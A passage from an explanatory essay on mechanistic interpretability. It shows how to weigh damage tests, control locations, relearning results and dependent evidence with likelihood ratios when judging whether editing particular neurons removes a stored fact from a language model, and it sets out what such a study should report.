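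Without good estimates, the engineer can try a range of values:

| Result | If the target is right | If the target is wrong | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low damage | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 1.0 to 2.3 |
| Fact stays forgotten | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 1.5 to 8.0 |

Starting from even odds, the combined result lies between 0.60 and 0.95, so the second digit of 0.84 means very little. Engineers who find a range too precise could use grades instead. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) outlines a system that grades claims from A to E and suggests comparing that system with other ways of combining evidence.

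### Results that depend on each other

Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if, once we know whether the target is right, the amount of damage doesn't help predict the result of the relearning test. This may not hold, since Boglioni and colleagues found signs that some facts are hard to unlearn whichever method is used. On their larger model, SimNPO and the oracle leaked the details of largely the same people, though few people were involved. Other facts may be easy to remove from almost anywhere, with little damage and little chance that they return.

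*Evaluation of tuberculosis diagnostic test accuracy using Bayesian latent class analysis* deals with the same problem in medicine. It warns that multiplying the probabilities of dependent tests leads to wrong inferences, and conditions each test on the results of the earlier ones instead. For the athlete, this means

$$P(\text{low, lasting} \mid \text{right}) = P(\text{low} \mid \text{right}) \times P(\text{lasting} \mid \text{low, right})$$

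and likewise for a wrong target. Suppose that among edits with low damage, the fact stays forgotten 80% of the time at right targets and 40% at wrong ones. The second ratio is then 2 instead of 3.5, and the final probability is 0.75 instead of 0.84.

Dependence can also strengthen the evidence. Edits at wrong locations may cause little damage mainly because they are weak. If so, the fact should return easily. If the fact stays forgotten after 5% of low-damage edits at wrong locations and 60% of those at right locations, the second ratio is 12 and the final probability is 0.95. Comparing edits that affect the target equally removes some of this dependence, but two edits that block the same answers can still differ in how long the effect lasts.

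Counting the same evidence repeatedly is an easier mistake to make. Suppose the engineer runs five general benchmarks and all show low damage. Treating these as five independent results gives odds of $1.5^5 = 7.6$ and a probability of 0.88. If the benchmarks all measure the same broad ability, the last four add almost nothing, and the probability should stay near 0.60. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* points out that repeating even a weak test eventually gives the right diagnosis, but only if the repetitions are independent given the patient's true state.

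### How control locations change the ratio

The 0.4 probability of low damage at a wrong target was a guess, and tests at control locations can correct it. Suppose the guess carries as much weight as five earlier cases, two of them with low damage. If the engineer tests one control location and finds equally low damage there, the estimate rises to three out of six, or 0.5. The ratio for low damage then falls from 1.5 to 1.2, and the probability that the target is right, given low damage, falls from 0.60 to 0.55. If further controls keep showing low damage about as often as right targets do, the ratio approaches 1 and low damage stops being evidence about the location.

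Random locations may be poor stand-ins for the wrong locations an engineer would choose. A flawed tracing method may tend to pick the attribute-extraction stage, where an edit can show few side effects without removing the fact.

An experiment by Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, shows how much the choice of control can matter. Models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The sentence made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Eftekharizadeh then tested whether the models used the same cue internally when they explained their answers. In the strongest case, a direction fitted to the cue had a larger effect than a random direction with matching geometry, on all three seeds. The result would have passed if that had been the only control, but a direction fitted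 in the same way to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect.

The engineer can borrow this idea by shuffling the sports among the athletes, rerunning the tracing method and editing whichever neurons it picks. Suppose 11 of 20 such locations show low damage. If that frequency replaces the guess, the ratio is $0.6/0.55 = 1.09$, and low damage raises the probability only to 0.52. The relearning result then raises it to 0.79, if its own ratio is accurate. To check that ratio, the engineer has to run the relearning test at the control locations too, because a fact that is easy to remove anywhere would also stay forgotten there.

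A control can also strongly support the suspected location. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) shifted the activations of neurons that it had linked to particular languages, then shifted random neurons in the same layers by the same standardised amount. On Llama-3.1-8B, shifting the random neurons had about 1% as much effect on the target language, and it harmed other languages as much as the target one. This is good evidence that the choice of neurons matters for the target effect. It is weaker evidence about damage, because the two shifts weren't compared at equal target effect.

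### What different patterns suggest

A single ratio for "damage" leaves out information about where the damage falls and when it disappears. The table gives the likeliest explanation for some common patterns:

| Pattern | Likely explanation | Consequence for the location claim |
|---|---|---|
| Damage is worst close to the target | The target shares structure with its neighbours | Little change, if the best control locations show the same damage |
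| Damage vanishes with another ablation value | The first value disrupted later layers | The original damage is no evidence against the location |
| Damage is similar at every location | The method is too disruptive, or the target is entangled throughout the model | No change, because the ratio is about 1 |
| There is no damage, but the required consequences don't follow | The edit suppressed one form of the answer | Less probable |
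| There is no damage, and the removal lasts | The edit reached the mechanism, or the fact was easy to remove anywhere | More probable, if control locations do worse |

The engineer should check for the second and third patterns before calculating anything, because in both cases the damage is better evidence about the method or the target than about the location.

The fourth pattern can outweigh evidence of low damage. Suppose the model stops naming the athlete's sport but still picks basketball in a multiple-choice question. If that happens after 20% of edits at right targets and 70% of edits at wrong ones, the likelihood ratio is 0.29. Combined with the evidence of low damage, this result lowers the probability that the edit hit the right target from 0.50 to 0.30.

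### Using the edit and explaining the model

Deciding whether an edit is good enough to use is separate from deciding whether it supports a claim about the mechanism. Suppose the engineer's edit causes low damage but the fact returns after relearning, so the probability that the edit targets the right mechanism is only 0.36. If a company runs the model on its own servers and users can't retrain it, suppressing the fact may be enough. If the company plans to release the weights, the edit is inadequate because anyone could retrain the model to recover the fact.

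The opposite case is an edit that lasts but causes high damage. The probability that it targets the right mechanism is 0.70, but a sports website could hardly use a model that has also forgotten other basketball players. The damage limit for practical use should be based on what users need, and it can differ from the limit that best separates right targets from wrong ones.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) includes targeted effects without harm to unrelated capabilities in its checklist for useful research. That is a sensible requirement for an edit, but an edit can meet it without revealing how the model works. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) makes a similar distinction in unlearning, treating evidence about where a model stores a fact as one input to the decision about which weights to update. An engineer may have good reasons to edit elsewhere.

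Researchers disagree about how much an edit reveals about the mechanism. Hase and colleagues argue that if tracing and editing answer different questions, a successful edit adds no support to a localization claim. In the terms used here, its likelihood ratio would be 1. Guo and colleagues are more hopeful and suggest using unlearning to test interpretability methods, since researchers rarely know the true mechanism and need another way to compare the methods. Their results suggest that both sides are partly right, because only the multiple-choice questions clearly separated fact lookup from attribution patching. The ratio can therefore be near 1 for a basic test and well above 1 for a demanding one.

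Even a high probability doesn't settle what kind of claim the engineer can make. Joshi and colleagues distinguish a control handle, a place where an intervention changes the behaviour, from the mechanism behind that behaviour. The 200 neurons could be a sufficient handle without being necessary, because other neurons might also supply the fact. To claim that the fact is stored only in these 200, the engineer would also need to rule out the others.

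### What to report

Researchers often leave out the assumptions that connect an intervention's result to a claim about the mechanism. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked ten interpretability papers and found no section devoted to such assumptions. A wider check of 30 papers also found none, but it covered only abstracts and basic details, where such a section would rarely appear. They recommend that authors list each assumption, test it or say what finding would count against it, and explain how the conclusion changes if it fails. In the athlete example, one assumption is that the edit doesn't work through a pathway the model normally doesn't use.

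The wording of the claim needs the same care. Joshi and colleagues had a language model compare 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them, and about half allowed a stronger reading than the method supports. This figure is rough, since estimates from seven language models given the same task ranged from 34% to 66%.

Choices in the analysis can change the conclusion too. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared many defensible ways of analysing the same model on the same task. About 48% of them attributed the behaviour to early layers and 44% to late layers. Two analyses picked at random disagreed about the layers or the size of the circuit 73% of the time. An engineer who tried several tracing methods should therefore report the results of all of them, including any that conflict with the chosen explanation.

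For the athlete, the report could contain the following:

| What to state | In this case |
|---|---|
| The claim | Either "editing these neurons removes the fact" or "these neurons store the fact" |
| Choices made before the test | The rule for selecting neurons, the 3-point limit and the list of required consequences |
| Target effect and size of the edit | 90% of phrasings, and how far the weights moved here and at the control locations |
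| Damage | 2 points on near neighbours, the results for other groups, and the smallest loss the test could have detected |
| Control locations | 11 of 20 locations from shuffled labels caused low damage |
| Lasting removal | The relearning result, with the same test on a model that only suppresses the fact and on one that never learned it |
| Probabilities | The starting odds, both ratios, the final 0.79 and the range under other assumptions |
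| Explanations still open | The neurons may hold only part of the fact, or the fact may be easy to remove anywhere |
| Scope | One athlete, one model, questions in English |

A report should include the size of each edit, because a difference in size can undermine a comparison that otherwise looks fair. In Eftekharizadeh's experiment, a fourth model passed one of the tests, but the real and control interventions had changed its activations by different amounts. Eftekharizadeh reported both the pass and this mismatch instead of changing the criterion afterwards.

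If the edit does no better than the controls, the engineer should report that the location claim is "not established", the wording Eftekharizadeh recommends. The neurons may still carry the fact in a form that this edit couldn't affect at this strength.
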